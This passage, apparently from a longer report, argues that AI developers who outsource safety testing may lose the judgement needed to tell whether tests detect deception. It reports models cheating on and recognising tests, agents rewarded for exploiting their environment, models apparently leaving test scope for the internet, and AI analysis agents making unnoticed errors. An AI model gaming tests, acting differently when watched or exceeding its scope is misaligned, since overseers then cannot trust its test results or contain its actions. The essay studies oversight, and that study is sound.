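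The inquiry left out the questions that would have revealed most about OpenAI's oversight. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the attack and whether its planned repairs would help. The team also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers as well. The inquiry shows that OpenAI could help outsiders answer a question it had agreed to, but not whether OpenAI would have noticed a wrong answer.

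### Whether the conditions hold

There seems to be no study of whether the conditions that weakened Fiat also hold for AI safety work. Most answers have to be inferred from the industrial cases and the events of 2026, although sources argue part of the case about training.

Some of the knowledge is certainly not tacit, since researchers publish many papers, code and test problems, which pass easily between organisations. It is harder to write down how to tell whether a test result means anything. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Somebody then has to judge whether a model that behaves well in a test would also do so outside it, which probably takes experience with that model. If so, the tacit part of safety work is mostly judging results,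 and a developer needs that skill even if it buys everything else.

The dependence on training is better documented. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argued that to find the root cause of an incident, outsiders need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Removing some of the data and seeing how the behaviour changes would also help. The Next Web reported that OpenAI itself found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which is a reason to examine the training.

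An outsider with only the finished model could record such behaviour but would struggle to trace it to a reward. Correcting it looks like a systemic innovation in Chesbrough and Teece's sense, because a new reward may change how well the model does ordinary work, and the company may then have to redesign its monitoring. Testing whether a finished model can do a particular task is closer to what they call an autonomous innovation, which does not require changes elsewhere. By this reasoning, which goes beyond what the sources argue, a developer can buy capability tests fairly safely but should be reluctant to outsource finding and correcting the causes of such behaviour.

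Who learns depends on the arrangement. Irregular has tested models from at least four developers, while each developer knows mainly how its own models behave, so Irregular may have the kind of advantage that Denso had over Toyota. METR published its findings, so OpenAI and its competitors can read them. But the three investigators also learned how to work through an enormous and confusing set of records, and a report conveys little of that skill. Anthropic's staff presumably learned most about Irregular's tests when they read the records themselves.

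How quickly a developer could replace lost staff is the hardest part to judge. The field has grown and researchers often move between companies, so a developer has a better choice of recruits than Britain's submarine builders had in 2003. But Cohen and Levinthal's point about firm-specific knowledge still applies, and AI changes much faster than submarines do. Suppose a company takes three months to hire a specialist, who then needs six months to learn its systems. If the company produces an important new model every three months, it will have to assess three models before the specialist is fully useful.

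### The argument for decay

A developer could lose its judgement through decisions that each seem sensible. It might first outsource the tests of its models' hacking ability to a contractor with better simulated networks. The engineers who built those tests would move to other urgent work. A year later, it might outsource its deception tests to a group that has more experience and has studied several companies' models, leaving only a few people in-house to manage the contracts. If the group then reported no sign of deception in the newest model, none of them could tell whether the test would have detected any.

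No source shows a developer going through all these steps. They are the four mechanisms of decay applied to a new kind of work, but there is reason to expect more damage here than in manufacturing. Fiat discovered that its specifications were vague when parts did not work together and projects ran late. A developer would get no such warning from a safety test that misses a fault, because the report would be as clean as one for a safe model.

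This could even favour the worse contractor. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous tendency. A good contractor detects 9 of them, a poor one detects 3, and neither raises false alarms. The good contractor passes 91 models and the poor one passes 97. To a manager who cannot judge the tests, the poor contractor's results look better, and they also delay fewer launches. The company would discover the poor contractor's failure only if one of the seven dangerous models it missed caused visible harm.

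Competition among suppliers, which Quinn recommended, gives less protection if all the firms choose the same supplier. Four of the leading developers used Irregular, and a single fault affected them all.

Some customers may also understand less than their contractors about what a test involves. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test. He said that his company would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to build it responsibly. One developer dismissed this concern and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. This is one supplier's account of an unnamed customer, but if it is accurate, the supplier understood the danger better than the customer did.

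### The argument against

AI developers keep much that Fiat and Railtrack gave up. They train the models, store the records and employ the engineers who can change both. Railtrack depended on contractors to tell it the condition of its rails, whereas Anthropic could review its 141,006 test runs without asking Irregular, even though some had taken place in Irregular's environment. In the other case, METR was the outsider and had to ask OpenAI for every record it read.

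The best reason to doubt the analogy is that AI developers still employ engineers who train models. But Boeing also kept thousands of engineers, and an engineer who is very good at training models may have no particular skill at telling whether a model is concealing something.

Much outside research also doesn't replace work that a developer used to do. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, and OpenAI conducted its own investigation at the same time. Academics publish safety papers whether or not any company wants them. By Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning, a developer should want more of its own safety researchers as the outside field grows.

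People can also carry tacit knowledge between organizations. Greenblatt came from Redwood, worked under contract to METR and spent days among OpenAI's researchers. Such exchanges should keep both sides better informed than a contract that delivers only a report, but they make independence harder to protect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and its auditors, in either direction. This makes sense for keeping auditors impartial, but it would also slow the movement of know-how.

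Finally, outsiders notice things that insiders overlook. The outside investigators at OpenAI questioned how the company had chosen its records, and the answer gave everyone a fuller picture of the attack. A developer that refused outside help to keep its own staff in practice would lose this scrutiny. It would also be checking its own work, which Brundage and colleagues say has worked badly in other industries.

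For these reasons, a large developer is unlikely to soon lose the ability to do safety research at all, or to bring outsourced work back in-house. The arguments are weaker for specialised tests, where the outsider has the experience and the developer may have only one or two people who can follow the details.

### How outsiders depend on developers

Toyota suspected that its supplier, Denso, was withholding cost information. In AI safety, the developer is the customer, and it usually has the information, so outside testers have to ask for it. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Because developers give access voluntarily, Chan said, "you have to stay on their good side". Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing,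 scope and publication of outside assessments.

The Hugging Face inquiry shows this dependence even though OpenAI cooperated. The investigators used OpenAI's models to analyse the records, and at first they could process only 40 million tokens a minute. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.) OpenAI raised the limit to 180 million on their second visit and 400 million on their third, and gave them free use worth roughly $400,000. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, although METR said that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

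METR acknowledged that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its main conclusions.

This suggests that outside testers could hollow out as well. A tester who sees the newest models for only a few days falls out of practice with them, just like an engineer who only reads suppliers' reports. If a developer let its own team shrink at the same time, neither side would know enough to correct the other. Britain's submarine programme got into trouble in much the same way.

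### Research that AI systems do

Developers can also hand safety research to AI systems. The investigators at OpenAI had little choice but to do so, because many of their roughly 1,300 records ran to millions of tokens. A record of two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all the records were that long, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them.

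The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often directed further agents. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. According to METR, the agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and their reports were often hard to follow and left out the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but even a single message was hard to interpret without a lot of context, so they often had to defer to the agents.

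The researchers were experienced and knew that the tool was unreliable, but they still could not fully judge its work. Greenblatt also estimated that the tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accounted for roughly 5% of the agents' activity in the incident under investigation. A model may well share weaknesses with the models it examines, so a developer that relies on a model for this work needs some check that doesn't depend on that model.

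Handing work to a company's own AI system has some advantages over outsourcing, because the system cannot leave for a competitor and the company can rerun the same analysis or give it to a different model. But the staff lose practice just as they would if a contractor did the work. A human contractor's engineers at least learn from the problems they solve. An AI system may retain nothing unless somebody saves the lesson or trains a later model on it, so it is possible that nobody learns. This, again, is an inference from the theory of outsourcing.

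Pedota took a more hopeful view in *Minds and machines* (2026), which draws on 40 interviews at eight Italian firms that both use and sell AI. Pedota argued that absorptive capacity no longer depends on people alone. A firm can train a model on an experienced employee's decisions and so keep some of her tacit knowledge after she leaves. Its accumulated data also help it learn from new information, even in fields where its staff know little. If this is right, a developer that loses safety researchers but keeps their records has lost less competence than Fiat did.

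Pedota concluded that firms still need experts, because models go wrong when conditions change and it takes someone who knows the field to recognise that the output no longer makes sense. Pedota used the term "cognitive duality" for the necessary combination, in which experts in the subject and experts in AI work closely enough to correct both the model and each other. In safety research, a model trained on the judgements of good researchers might keep finding the kinds of deception they knew about, but someone would still have to notice a new kind.

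The evidence for this view is limited. All eight firms had fewer than 250 employees, and their work included credit scoring and medical ultrasound. Pedota relied on what managers and technical staff said about a technology their companies sell, and did not measure whether anyone's judgement had improved. Pedota also warned that the findings might not apply to very large firms.

### Signs of decay

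A developer could find out whether its judgement is declining before an accident reveals it. The following checks are inferences from the cases. The industrial cases suggest that the trend over several years matters more than a single good result.

The most direct way to check whether a developer has kept its technical competence is to have its staff reproduce an outside result. They would analyze the contractor's raw records before reading the contractor's conclusions, then compare the two. A disagreement would not prove the staff wrong, but they should be able to explain it. If they could reproduce or explain eight of ten results within a week in 2026, but only four of ten within a month in 2028, the company would have good reason to worry, unless the tests had become much harder.

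Staff should also be able to write the scope of a test without the contractor's help, including what the test should detect, what result would count as a failure and which systems the model must leave alone. Anthropic thought its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly specified which systems were in and out of scope. It would be a warning sign if the contractor drafted every scope and the developer approved each one unchanged.

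A developer could also check whether it would be able to run the test if the contractor left. It could rehearse this once a year on its own machines, without the contractor's staff. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July 2026. Its account does not give the time it would have needed to restart them without Irregular, but any developer could work that out in advance.

It would also help to record who first finds each mistake in outsourced work (the developer's own staff, the contractor, a competitor or a journalist) and how long each warning takes to reach someone with the authority to stop a test.

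A company might pass all these checks because of one very good researcher. It should repeat them while she is on holiday.
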